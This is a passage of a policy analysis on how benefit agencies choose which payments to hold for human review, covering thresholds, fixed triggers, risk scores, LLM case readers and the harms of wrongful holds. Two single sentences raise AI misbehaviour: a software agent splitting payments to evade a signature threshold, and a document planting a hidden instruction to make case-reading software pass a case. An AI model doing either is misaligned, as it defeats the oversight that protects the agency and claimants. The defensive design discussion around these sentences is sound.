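Raising a threshold also affects payments already in the queue. The Social Security Administration's *Increase of the Amount of an SSI Underpayment that Requires a Prepayment* (2024) told staff that the software would remove most holds below the new threshold in a single run a week later. In a small group of cases, lifting the hold would have released the entire sum at once, even where the law required instalments, so SSA had to replace it with a different hold. Before changing a threshold, an agency should test whether any existing hold is the only thing enforcing another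 rule.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) made the change to reduce delay. Its *Progress with Timely Delivery of Payments to People Receiving SSI* (2024) reports that the wait for a first instalment was "now dramatically reduced", and that SSA had released $901 million in back payments by June. It does not report how many back payments between $5,000 and $15,000 reviewers had been correcting. In the formula's terms, SSA acted on D but published nothing about p or q.

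Some payments also missed the review that the old rule required. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Supplemental Security Income Underpayments* (2026) examined a sample of 100 back payments made between July 2021 and July 2024. Of the 55 that needed a review, 12 had no evidence of one. Employees had to add each case to a control log by hand, and SSA experts told the auditors that nobody reviews a case that is missing from the log. The software should create the queue entry itself when it places the hold.

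### Second and third signatures

For the old-age, survivors and disability payments in the 2019 audit, SSA required a second employee to rework any manual back payment above $6,000. An older audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General had tested approvals from $3,000, so SSA raised this threshold while the one for SSI stayed the same. National policy allowed the second check to happen after the money was sent, although some centres required it beforehand.

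Auditors found errors in 27 of the 160 records they examined. Second reviewers had approved 21 of those 27, which contained $215,131 in errors. In one, an employee misapplied the limit on what one family can receive and the second reviewer approved the result, so four children received $46,876 less than they were due.

These results cannot be used to calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch, because the auditors could not count errors that reviewers had already corrected. The reviews may have helped, since 22% of payments with a second review were wrong (39 of 181), compared with 37% of those without one (11 of 30). But those 11 errors came from only six records, and employees may have skipped the review in cases that differed in other ways.

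SSA has also used three levels of approval. Its Single Payment System, created in 2002, handles payments that the agency's main software cannot make, such as money due to a dead beneficiary's relatives. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Controls over Single Payment System Payments* (2010), one employee could release a payment of up to $6,000 by entering a PIN. Larger payments needed a second PIN from an expert or team leader, and payments of $50,000 or more needed a third from a manager.

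Auditors searched more than 2.5 million payments and found eight that needed three people's PINs but had gone out with two. In one case, an employee rejected a payment of $60,848 and then approved it after further review, which made that employee its new originator. A colleague supplied the second PIN. The software still counted the person who had first entered the payment three months earlier as the first signatory, so it let the new originator supply the last PIN as well. This meant one person could have changed the bank account at the start and released the money at the end. All eight payments were correct, and SSA fixed the software in August 2010.

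In any new system, a sign-off should apply to one version of a payment, so that changing the amount, payee or bank account cancels the sign-off. This matters even more if software can edit a payment after a person has approved it.

Auditors also checked the accuracy of 164 of the larger payments and found none that were improper, but this doesn't show whether the third signature prevented any improper payments. The requirement may also delay payments to claimants. In July 2024, a blogger at Social Security News complained that cases needing a third signature could take several months and that inflation was pushing more cases over the threshold. SSA does not announce the threshold, but the blogger guessed that it was about $50,000, the same as in 2010.

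If a beneficiary is in dire need and the Social Security Administration (SSA) has already established that benefits are due, a local office can issue a debit card on the spot. SSA's *Title II Immediate Payments* (2026) caps this payment at $5,000 or the unpaid benefits due, whichever is less, and requires a manager to approve every payment, however small. SSA pays any balance by another method. An agency could use the same design for urgent automated payments, releasing a capped part immediately and holding the rest, so that the claimant can buy food while a caseworker checks the case.

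### Payments that add up past the line

A threshold applied to each payment separately is easy to evade. A claimant, an employee or a software agent with a target for fast payments could split one payment of 15,000 into three of 5,000 and stay below a threshold of 6,500. Payments can also be split for legitimate reasons. The Social Security Administration's *Releasing SSI Underpayments of $50,000 or More* (2001) tells staff to use several payments because the system cannot issue one that large, and the Single Payment System had to divide any payment of $100,000 or more. If an agency based the number of signatures on the size of each part, $120,000 sent as three payments of $40,000 would need only two signatures per payment instead of the three required for the full amount.

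SSA avoids this problem in SSI by applying the line to the total owed. In one case from the 2026 audit, a recipient was due $12,822 in three instalments. The total was above the old $5,000 line, so the case needed a review before the first instalment, but auditors found no evidence of one.

A cumulative limit extends this idea to payments that nobody has labelled as parts of one larger payment. The system adds up everything it has paid or is about to pay to the same person over, say, 12 months, and holds the payment that takes the total past the threshold. It should keep a second total for each bank account, since one fraudster may claim under several names. Regular monthly payments that a caseworker has already approved should not count, or the system would eventually hold every long-standing pension.

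An agency can look for payments split to avoid the signature requirement by comparing how many fall just below the threshold with how many fall just above it. Many payments at 6,400 and none at 6,600 would deserve investigation. The cause may be harmless, for example if the law caps a common grant at 6,400. Raising the threshold would change where the payments cluster but wouldn't show why they do.

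### Small errors in large numbers

One faulty rule can do more damage than any single large payment. Suppose a programming mistake causes the agency to overpay 40,000 people by 30 each this month. The agency loses 1.2 million, but no payment comes near a threshold of 6,500, and the error would take years to trigger a cumulative limit for each person.

A batch limit applies to the whole payment file. The agency sets expected ranges for the number of payments, their total and their average, and an official must sign before a file outside those ranges can go to the bank. The agency can also cap the total that a program's account may release in a day, which would limit the losses from a runaway agent or a faulty rule. Overpayments to one group can cancel out underpayments to another in the overall total, so the agency should compare totals for each type of award and have staff check a sample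 whenever somebody changes a rule.

The timing of that check matters more than its cost. Reviewing 50 of the 40,000 payments would cost 2,000 at the earlier price of 40 each, and would almost certainly expose a mistake that affects all of them, provided the reviewers recalculate the award themselves. Finding the mistake would save 840,000 if the agency could otherwise have recovered 30% of the money. But if all the payments are held during the check, the delay does 600,000 of harm when the rule is sound, so the check is worthwhile only if the chance of a faulty rule is above about 42%. If the agency calculates the payments a week early and finishes checking before they are due, nobody waits, and the check is worthwhile if that chance is above about one in 400.

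None of these limits will identify someone who should have received more. In the 2019 audit, $190,247 of the $244,768 in errors was money that SSA had failed to pay. Those cases involved payments large enough to need a second check, but the 2026 audit estimated that SSA had also never paid 1.1 million smaller sums due to SSI recipients or their survivors. These totaled $291 million, or about $265 each. In the sampled cases where SSA had closed a living person's record, the money had been pending for an average of 18 years. The SSA Office of the Inspector General suggested that the system alert employees to unpaid sums on closed records, which would reveal them whatever their size.

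## Choosing the risk criteria that send a payment to a caseworker

Most benefit payments are small, so many wrong ones fall below any practical value threshold. A risk criterion can send some of them to a caseworker based on another feature of the case. An agency can use fixed triggers, predictive scores, software that reads the whole case file, or random selection. Fixed triggers are the easiest to explain to a claimant, and most agencies should probably start with them.

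### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger holds every payment that has a particular feature, which people choose in advance.

| Trigger | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's bank details changed recently | A thief redirecting someone else's benefit; a mistyped account number | An impostor who gave their own account when first applying; any error in the award itself |
| Two records conflict, such as declared income and an employer's wage report | Undeclared or out-of-date income | Cash income; facts missing from both records |
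| The award is backdated by more than a set period | An effective date that is too early | An effective date that is too late |
| The software read a document with low confidence | Mistakes in reading blurred or handwritten documents | Confident misreadings; clear documents with false contents |
| The case has a feature that the system's rules do not cover | Errors in rare situations that the designers knowingly left out | Errors in situations that nobody thought of |

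People change banks for ordinary reasons, so nearly every hold on changed bank details will be a false hold. But the check is quick, because a caseworker can ring the claimant. The caseworker should use a number the agency had before the change, since a thief may have replaced the phone number too. If these holds still take too much time, the agency could limit them to cases where a large back payment falls due within, say, 30 days of the change.

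The trigger for backdated awards protects the agency better than the claimant, because an effective date that is too late produces no large back payment to hold. An agency can add a second trigger for awards that start after the application date, so that a caseworker checks whether the claimant has lost months of benefit.

Michigan's health and human services department uses software to copy figures from pay stubs and other documents, and staff can verify the figures afterwards, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, is a food benefit that US states administer with federal money. A rule that holds a payment when the software reports low confidence would miss a $1,350 wage misread as $1,850 with high confidence. Many pay stubs also print a year-to-date total, so another rule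 could hold the payment if the wage does not fit that total.

Conflicting records need the most care. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which appears to have used fixed rules. It classed any mismatch, however small, as fraud and gave the claimant ten days to respond. It also averaged a person's income instead of using individual pay cheques. Suppose someone earned 6,000 between January and March and nothing afterwards. Averaged over the year, that is 500 a month, which conflicts with their truthful statement that they earned nothing in June.

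Within two years the agency had accused more than 40,000 people. According to States Newsroom, the state's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud. Some of those claimants may still have been overpaid by mistake, so the share whose payments were correct may be lower than 93%. The agency demanded the money back with heavy penalties, and more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. The mismatches were a reason to question claimants, but the agency treated them as proof of fraud.

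A better trigger compares records for the same month and holds the payment only if the difference would change the award by more than a set amount. Without that threshold, people can lose benefits they are entitled to because they reported slightly different incomes on two aid applications, a risk that Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes.

Totals from large data-matching exercises also need checking. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported in May that it had compared SNAP data from 29 state agencies with federal databases and found at least $3 billion a year of potential fraud, waste and abuse. It was still verifying the flags with the states, so the figure is an estimate based on mismatches, not a total of confirmed wrong payments. Ohio and Georgia have disputed separate findings by the department's inspector general, saying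 the method identified errors incorrectly. Ohio got its estimate cut by tens of millions of dollars, according to a Politico article excerpted in Global Food Institute's *Stacy Dean Weighs In on Public Trust Amid SNAP Scrutiny*.

Holds on correct payments also add up across triggers. Five triggers that each hold 2% of correct payments can together hold almost 10% if they rarely overlap. An agency should record which trigger caused each hold and what the caseworker then changed, and drop the triggers that seldom lead to a correction. It might keep such a trigger if the rare error it catches is very costly, such as when a thief takes someone's whole back payment.

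### What a risk score does to the queue

A predictive model combines many features into one estimate, so it can select a payment that no single trigger would catch. Its usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all payments that are wrong.

In an invented example, an agency has 100,000 payments ready and 2% of them are wrong. Its risk score selects 60% of the wrong payments and 10% of the right ones.

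| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Right payments | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,000 | 89,000 | 100,000 |

The score is six times as likely to select a wrong payment as a right one, yet only 10.9% of the payments in the queue are wrong, because the agency started with 49 right payments for every wrong one. If reviewers catch 60% of the 1,200 wrong payments they see, they correct 720, or 36% of the original 2,000 errors. Each correction takes about 15 reviews.

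Let p be the share of all payments that are wrong, s the share of wrong payments that the score selects, and g the share of right payments that it selects. The share of the queue that is wrong is then:

p × s ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × g]

| Payments that are wrong (p) | Wrong payments selected (s) | Right payments selected (g) | Payments held | Share of the queue that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 10% | 11,000 | 10.9% |
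| 2% | 90% | 10% | 11,600 | 15.5% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 6,100 | 19.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 15,000 | 40.0% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 10% | 10,250 | 2.9% |

Halving the share of correct payments that the score selects raises the proportion of incorrect payments in the queue more than selecting 90% of incorrect payments instead of 60%. The agency may still prefer the second change because reviewers would check 600 more incorrect payments.

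The last row resembles a search for fraud. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that fraud is rare in benefits, as it is in banking, so developers have little data to train a model on and the results contain many false positives and negatives. Ordinary mistakes are much more common. An agency that wants accurate payments should therefore build its score to find errors of every kind, and consider fraud only after someone has looked at the case.

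A score also changes the right value threshold. In the earlier example, 2% of payments were wrong and review was worth its cost above about 6,500. With the other values unchanged, the threshold falls to about 1,160 for the payments this score selects, 10.9% of which are wrong, and rises to about 14,500 for the rest, 0.9% of which are wrong. An agency could hold high-scoring payments above the lower threshold and all payments above the higher one.

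An agency could also rank the queue by multiplying each payment's chance of error by the money at stake. A payment of 9,000 with a 3% chance of error has an expected loss of 270, so it comes before a payment of 300 with a 30% chance, whose expected loss is 90. Nevada does something similar for SNAP, using a product from SAS, a data and AI company. The product scores every active case each month, and staff can sort the cases by likelihood of error and dollars at risk. These cases are already in payment, so correcting an error keeps it from recurring in later months.

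### What a score learns to find

A model can learn to predict only the kinds of error in its training records. In SNAP, those records come largely from quality control reviews, in which officials recheck a sample of cases to calculate each state's payment error rate. The rate includes both overpayments and underpayments, but for fiscal year 2026 it excludes errors of $58 or less unless the household was ineligible, according to USDA. If a state trains a model only on the errors that count toward the rate, the model will not be trained to flag a household that receives $50 a month too little, although that household loses $600 a year.

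The Better Government Lab, a research group, studied these records for 2017 to 2023 in *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026). One of the most useful predictors was a household's benefit as a share of the maximum. Households near the maximum had more errors large enough to count, while those on small benefits tended to have errors below that size. This is presumably partly because an overpayment cannot be larger than the household's whole benefit.

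Another predictor was the ratio of housing costs to income. A household that pays almost all its declared income in rent may have income that is missing from the file. It may also be falling into debt, or getting help from relatives. The ratio stands in for missing information, but it is also high for very poor tenants, so a score that relies on it will hold many of their correct payments.

Contrary to a common assumption, the lab found that self-employed claimants' cases often had small errors but were less likely than those of people with an ordinary employer to have errors above the federal threshold. Holding payments because a claimant is self-employed might therefore fill the caseworker's queue with cases that hardly affect the error rate. The lab wanted to confirm this finding with states that hold fuller data, because the public records omit households that should have received nothing.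 A model trained on those records would have no examples of payments to ineligible households, an error that can waste the whole payment.

A model's own selections can further narrow the data used to update it. SAS expects Nevada's model to become more precise as it takes in more monthly data. That is plausible if the data include cases that the model did not select. If staff review only high-scoring cases, the new data will include a great deal about those cases but almost nothing about errors in the rest, and the agency may take the lack of recorded errors as evidence that the rest are fine.

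### Software that reads the whole case file

A caseworker who reads a whole file may notice that a landlord's letter mentions a second adult, or that a pay stub comes from an undeclared employer. A trigger would need a rule for each of these details, and a score usually relies on database fields, which may not include either one. A language model can compare the documents directly.

Software that checks documents for conflicts can't find income that no document mentions, and it may accept forged papers that agree with each other. It can also misread a page or invent a discrepancy, and a document could contain a hidden instruction to pass the case. An agency should require the software to point to the conflicting passages, so that a caseworker can check them quickly instead of trusting its summary.

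Michigan uses a tool of this general kind before it approves SNAP cases. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) combines AI with rules-based indicators to look for errors and inconsistencies. The department told States Newsroom that its case reader uses Google's Vertex AI. That platform supports both generative AI and other machine-learning models, so this does not show which type Michigan uses.

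In March 2026, David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool had done 17,500 case reads in three months. In about 1,500 reads, it had caught more than $150,000 of potential errors, Michigan Public reported, or about $100 per read. Blake attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500 reads, which would be less than $9 per read. The 1,500 may be the reads that produced a flag, or a separate batch.

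On either reading, $150,000 is small compared with Michigan's wrong payments. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, put a 10% share of the state's SNAP benefits at about $300 million a year, which implies total benefits of about $3 billion. At the state's 2025 error rate of 9.89%, wrong payments come to roughly $74 million every three months, and $150,000 is about 0.2% of that. The tool may have saved more. States usually approve a household for six or 12 months at a time, so an error at approval recurs every month, and Knezek may have counted only the first month.

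The most important missing figure is how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case. Blake notes that state officials have not disclosed it. If all 1,500 reads produced a flag and caseworkers confirmed 1,200 of them, the tool would be remarkably good. If they confirmed only 150, it would have sent 1,350 correct cases for extra checks, and most of the "potential" $150,000 might not exist.

To judge the tool, Michigan would also need to publish how many awards caseworkers changed, how many of those changes raised a benefit, and how many errors a full manual review found in cases that the tool had passed. Knezek told the senators that the tool could scan every case "in a perfect environment" before the money goes out. That would improve coverage, but it would also produce many more false flags unless the false flag rate is very low. At a rate of 5%, for instance, scanning 100,000 correct cases would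 send 5,000 of them to staff.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked for some of this evidence. Its staff attorney wanted to know whether the tool makes more mistakes on complicated applications or those from people who speak English as a second language, Michigan Public reported. In a records request, the ACLU also sought documents about any false, fabricated or unreliable output. It also asked whether the state had followed federal rules before adopting the tool. Under USDA guidance, a state must notify the agency of advanced automation in SNAP or request a waiver, depending on what the technology does.

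### Holds by chance

Random holds are a poor way to find errors. If the agency in the base-rate example held a random 1% of the payments that its score had passed, reviewers would see 890 payments, and about eight would be wrong. But because every payment has the same chance of selection, random holds can reveal a new kind of fraud or a faulty rule that no trigger or model detects, and a fraudster cannot avoid selection by studying the criteria.

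Agencies need random holds mainly to measure the errors that the other criteria miss. SNAP's quality control reviews measure errors in a similar way after payment, since any household that receives the benefit in a given month may be selected. An agency that relies only on reviews after payment learns its error rate after it has sent the money.

### How cost sharing changes what states look for

States have bought these tools partly because SNAP errors are about to become expensive for them. Until now, the federal government has paid the full cost of the benefit. From 1 October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more may have to pay part of it:

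| State's error rate | Share of benefit costs that the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For the first year, a state can use its rate from fiscal year 2025 or 2026. After that, it must use the rate from three years earlier (American Public Human Services Association [APHSA], 2025). Bergh and Rosenbaum of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, who oppose the change, calculate that 35 states would have to pay based on their 2025 rates, for a total of about $9 billion in the first year.

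Rebecca Plevin investigated the states' response for the news site Proof News in *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*. Marketplace summarised her finding as states spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems. According to Blake's account of the investigation, Nevada has spent about $1 million on the SAS product and West Virginia nearly $900,000 on the same technology. West Virginia expects to have it fully working by early 2027, according to the same account.

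Because the scale has steps, correcting some errors saves a state far more than correcting others. Nevada's 2025 error rate was 6.22%, and SAS estimates that the state could owe $52 million. At a 5% share, that implies benefits of about $1.04 billion a year. Removing about $2.3 million of errors would bring the rate below 6%, which could save the state about $23 for each dollar of error corrected. Once the rate is safely below 6%, correcting more errors saves the state nothing under this rule.

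In the first two months, according to SAS, Nevada's caseworkers used the scores to identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments. If those errors would otherwise have continued for a year, correcting all of them would save about $1.56 million and lower the rate to about 6.07%, just short of the target. This estimate is rough because the official rate comes from a sample, but it helps explain why the state could find such a modest result attractive. Nevada says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. Neither the state's statement nor the vendor's announcement gives the number of correct cases the system flagged.

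Refusing an eligible household does not change a state's error rate, whereas approving a doubtful claim risks an error that counts towards it. Bergh and Rosenbaum explain that a separate measure covers these wrongful refusals, but it carries no comparable penalty. A caseworker who wants to protect the state's budget therefore has a reason to resolve doubts against the claimant, and so does anyone choosing which cases the software should flag.

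Florida's legislature provided $4 million for a vendor to find and correct wrong SNAP decisions with machine learning, and the state agency signed a contract on 11 September 2026. The vendor's tool cannot have caused the earlier rise in the state's unofficial error rate, from 14.49% through March to 14.61% through May, although WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) suggests from that rise that the effort has backfired.

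Florida might even gain from the higher rate. Cost sharing is delayed for states with the worst rates, and a final 2026 rate above roughly 13.3% would spare Florida until fiscal year 2030. Its official 2025 rate of 12.97% was too low for a delay, and Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that the state would owe about $900 million in fiscal year 2028 at that rate. If the $4 million tool had quickly lowered the 2026 rate to 13%, Florida could have lost the delay and owed far more than the tool's price.

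The pressure may also be producing real improvements. Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, which argues for keeping the deadline, reports lower preliminary error rates for 2026 in 38 states and the District of Columbia. Indiana's fell from 9.77% to 6.06%. The state had funded 65 posts for a central team that reviews additional cases before authorisation, and added alerts for common problems such as unreported changes in income and housing costs. Those alerts seem to be fixed triggers, so Indiana may have achieved a larger fall with caseworkers and simple rules than any state has yet shown with AI. But USDA has not verified the figures, and a lower rate could mean that a state pays people more accurately or that it refuses more eligible people.

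The rules may change before they take effect. Congress was considering a delay in late 2026 as part of farm bill negotiations. USDA also issued guidance in November that lets states recalculate their error rates after a court found that the agency had given them too little time to adapt, as WLRN reports.

### When one group waits more than another

A score can hold one group's correct payments much more often than another's, even if both groups have the same error rate. This difference does not appear in the totals for the whole queue. In this version of the base-rate example, 20,000 of the 100,000 claimants were born abroad, and 2% of payments are wrong in both groups.

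| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong payments held | 960 of 1,600 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Right payments held | 4,900 of 78,400 (6.25%) | 4,900 of 19,600 (25%) |
| Share of held payments that are wrong | 16.4% | 4.7% |

As before, the agency holds 11,000 payments, 1,200 of which are wrong. But a claimant born abroad whose payment is correct is four times as likely to wait for a caseworker.

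A model may produce this pattern because it uses nationality directly, as the Dutch childcare system did when it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Removing that field would not be enough if others, such as a short work history or foreign documents, carry much of the same information. The training records may also reflect whom officials chose to investigate. If they investigated one group more often, they will have found more of its errors, and the model will overestimate the group's risk.

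Sometimes a group's payments are wrong more often, perhaps because its members have irregular earnings. The agency might then accept more holds for that group, but it should still compare how often it holds correct payments in that group and in others. Ranking also affects whose payments are held. Knezek told Michigan's senators that households of one or two people had the most SNAP errors, while larger households had the largest errors in dollars. Ranking by dollars would therefore hold more payments to large families, while ranking by the likelihood of error might hold more payments to people who live alone.

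The Better Government Lab recommends testing a proposed rule on past quality control records before using it, and tried this with hypothetical rules for California. An agency can use such records to calculate, without delaying anyone's payment, how many correct payments the rule would have held in each group. It should repeat the test on live payments, since claimants and rules change. It should also hold some payments at random, because otherwise it will not know which of the released payments were correct.

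In 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine-learning model to help select claims for Targeted Case Review in Universal Credit, the country's main means-tested benefit. The programme reviews claims already in payment, so selection does not hold a new award, although a review can change later payments. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department credits Targeted Case Review with saving £1.7 billion.

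The Administrative Fairness Lab, a critic of the trial, says only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, so about four in five people go through a review that finds none. The figure appears to describe the whole review programme, not the new model. It is also hard to judge without knowing how many of all claims contain an error. A 21% success rate would be seven times as good as random selection if 3% of claims had an error, but only 1.4 times as good if 15% did. A fair trial would compare the model's selections with a random sample and with the current method.

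According to IBTimes UK, the Lab also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and people from outside the UK. The article gives no rates for these groups, so readers can't tell how much of the difference reflected real errors. DWP keeps some of the new model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. That is reasonable, since people could adjust their claims to avoid selection, but the department could still publish how many people in each group the model selects and how many of them had a correct payment.

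### What a human decision can and cannot repair

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and the UK answer such concerns by saying that staff decide every case the software selects. This is a real safeguard. Gilman told States Newsroom that under MiDAS, people accused of fraud could reach a human only by appealing to an administrative law judge. A caseworker who checked the mismatches first could have cleared many claimants before the agency demanded any money.

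But the caseworker decides only what happens to the payments the software has already selected. If the software holds a correct payment, the claimant has to wait until a caseworker releases it. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator suggests that the hold itself may count as an automated decision under UK law. The caseworker also never sees the wrong payments that the software releases, of which there are 800 in the base-rate example.

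Reviewers who treat all claimants alike do not correct unequal selection either. Suppose they wrongly refuse or cut 5% of the correct payments they see, whoever the claimant is. In the example with two groups, they would do this to 245 people in each group. That is 0.31% of the correct payments to people born in the country and 1.25%, or four times the rate, of those to people born abroad.

The caseworker also needs to know why the software selected the case. Arkansas once used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that people received through Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for more than a year and a half no one on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked. A caseworker who receives only a risk score, such as 87, has a similar difficulty, because they must either recheck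 the entire case or guess what raised the score. If a trigger held the payment because two records conflict, the caseworker can compare those records.

Some cases end without anyone deciding whether the payment was right. If a caseworker asks for a pay stub and the claimant misses the deadline, the agency may close the claim for lack of evidence. The claimant may still have been eligible, and in SNAP a wrongful closure would not raise the state's error rate. An agency that relies on human decisions as its safeguard should therefore count these closures separately and have a caseworker try to reach the claimant before closing the claim.

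## What it costs to hold a payment that was right

When an agency holds a correct payment, it pays the claimant late. Its accounts may show no loss, because most of the burden falls on the household, which pays interest and late fees and spends hours on the phone. Some entitled claimants also give up before the agency releases anything, and never get the money.

### Putting a figure on delay

In this invented example, a household lives on 2,000 a month, of which 800 is a benefit. One benefit payment arrives three weeks late, and the household has no savings, so it borrows the money.

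| Cost of the delay | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on the loan | 800 at 40% a year for 21 days | 18 |
| Late fee on the rent | 30% chance of a fee of 25 | 8 |
| Claimant's time | Two hours at 12 an hour | 24 |
| Agency's time | One phone call | 6 |
| Total | | 56 |

A household with savings would avoid the first two costs, so the same hold would cost about 30. A household that cannot borrow may go without food or heating, and 18 of interest is a poor measure of that harm. The payment's share of income matters for the same reason. A family missing 800 out of 900 will run out of spending it can put off sooner than a family missing 800 out of 2,000. An agency could give the harm of a hold more weight when the benefit makes up most of a household's income.

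The harm from a hold depends on when it falls as well as how long it lasts. A three-day hold that runs past the day rent is due may lead to a late fee, while a ten-day hold earlier in the month may not.

If the harm of delay is 56 instead of 15, the value threshold in the earlier example rises from about 6,500 to about 11,300. Claimants who give up could add more harm than everything in the table. If one entitled claimant in 50 drops out and loses six months of benefit, the average loss is 96 for every right payment held. The agency should count these cases as wrongful stops, because the result for the claimant is the same as a refusal. A rate of 2% is more than double the 0.86% at which review stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

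### Child benefit stopped on travel records

In August 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began suspending child benefit for families that appeared to have emigrated. It selected them with a fixed-rules data match, in which the Home Office compared claimants with airline records and told HMRC which ones seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

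The airline records included people who had booked but never boarded. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family had turned back after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other people flew out but came home by ferry or train, and the data didn't include those journeys. Others landed in Ireland and crossed the land border into Northern Ireland.

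HMRC knew that it could not tell from the records where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, and dropped about one match in eight. Even after that check, 39% of the 3,656 claimants whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. The experienced staff were not available for the main rollout, and HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the enquiry. The Home Office match also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

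HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not software, made each decision to suspend. But the checks that remained at that stage only removed people such as dead claimants, crown servants posted abroad and those already under enquiry. For most families, staff first looked for evidence of where they lived after the money had stopped, when they read the family's reply or, from late October, searched the payroll records after all. That search led HMRC to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November, using information it already had when it suspended them.

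HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September 2026 letter that about 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not, with 100 cases still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants (90%) were eligible. The results had been difficult to count. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gave a much higher total in January, and HMRC corrected its figures in March after finding recording errors, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

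HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. Judging by the weekly count of new enquiries and the monthly count of closed ones, eligible families probably waited about seven weeks, if HMRC opened their cases at the same pace as everyone else's. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children gets £44.95 a week, or about £315 over seven weeks. Across all 14,400 families, HMRC would have withheld between £2.7 million, if each had one child, and £4.5 million, if each had two. HMRC later paid the arrears, and by April it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

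Before the rollout, HMRC judged that the effect on eligible families would be a small administrative burden. Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions and requests for bank statements and medical records. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls, nearly one for every suspended claimant. The National Audit Office drew on media reports for the effects on family finances. In those reports, claimants described sudden loss of income and demands for repayment. The reports show that some families suffered, but not how many.

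HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October and restarted in March 2026 with 50 a week. It now checks payroll records first, includes ferry and rail journeys in the match, and gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends anything. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, of which nearly half were ineligible. Marks considers this an improvement on the first rollout, in which 39% were ineligible. The comparison may understate the improvement, because eligible cases closed sooner in the first rollout, and only 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible.

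### Unemployment claims stopped in California

California's hold was almost 60 times as large. In December 2020 the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) had a contractor, Thomson Reuters, screen all 9.7 million claims made during the pandemic against what it called industry-standard measures of fraud. EDD (2021) reported stopping payment on 1.4 million of them, mostly because it doubted claimants' identities. It had already paid the flagged claimants $19.5 billion.

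It is unclear whether the screening used fixed rules or a risk score. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's fiscal adviser, could not establish what information had led EDD to flag a claim, according to its briefing *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021). EDD suspended the accounts around 1 January and began notifying claimants on 6 January. Some people had already learned of the suspensions from a tweet, and requests to ID.me, the private company that checked identities for EDD, rose by an unexpected 300%, according to CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California*.

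Neither EDD nor the Legislative Analyst describes an official looking at an individual claim before payments stopped. The usual way to restart them was to pass an identity check with ID.me, so a claimant might have regained the benefit without any official reading the case.

EDD told about 1.1 million people to verify their identity. By 18 February, 409,000 had done so and 71,000 had given up or failed, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. EDD eventually confirmed 600,000 of the claims as legitimate, but those claimants had gone several weeks without payment, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). The state's average unemployment benefit was about $330 a week, so four weeks without payment would mean roughly $1,300 in missed benefits, not counting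 a temporary federal supplement of $300 a week. Most of the suspended claims were in a federal programme for self-employed workers, where the average benefit may have differed. Individual waits could be far longer, and FOX 11's *More than 800K California EDD claims paid out more than 21 days* describes a San Diego woman whose account EDD froze for five months over an identity check while she still had a car to pay for.

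California's Employment Development Department (EDD) asked Bank of America to freeze 344,000 of the debit cards on which it paid benefits, but had no plan for unfreezing those that belonged to legitimate claimants, the California State Auditor found. EDD struggled to undo the freeze, and has since built a central list of frozen accounts. But when it froze 345,000 disability insurance claims over suspected fraud in December 2021, many of the resulting calls went unanswered, according to LAist.

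### People who never reply

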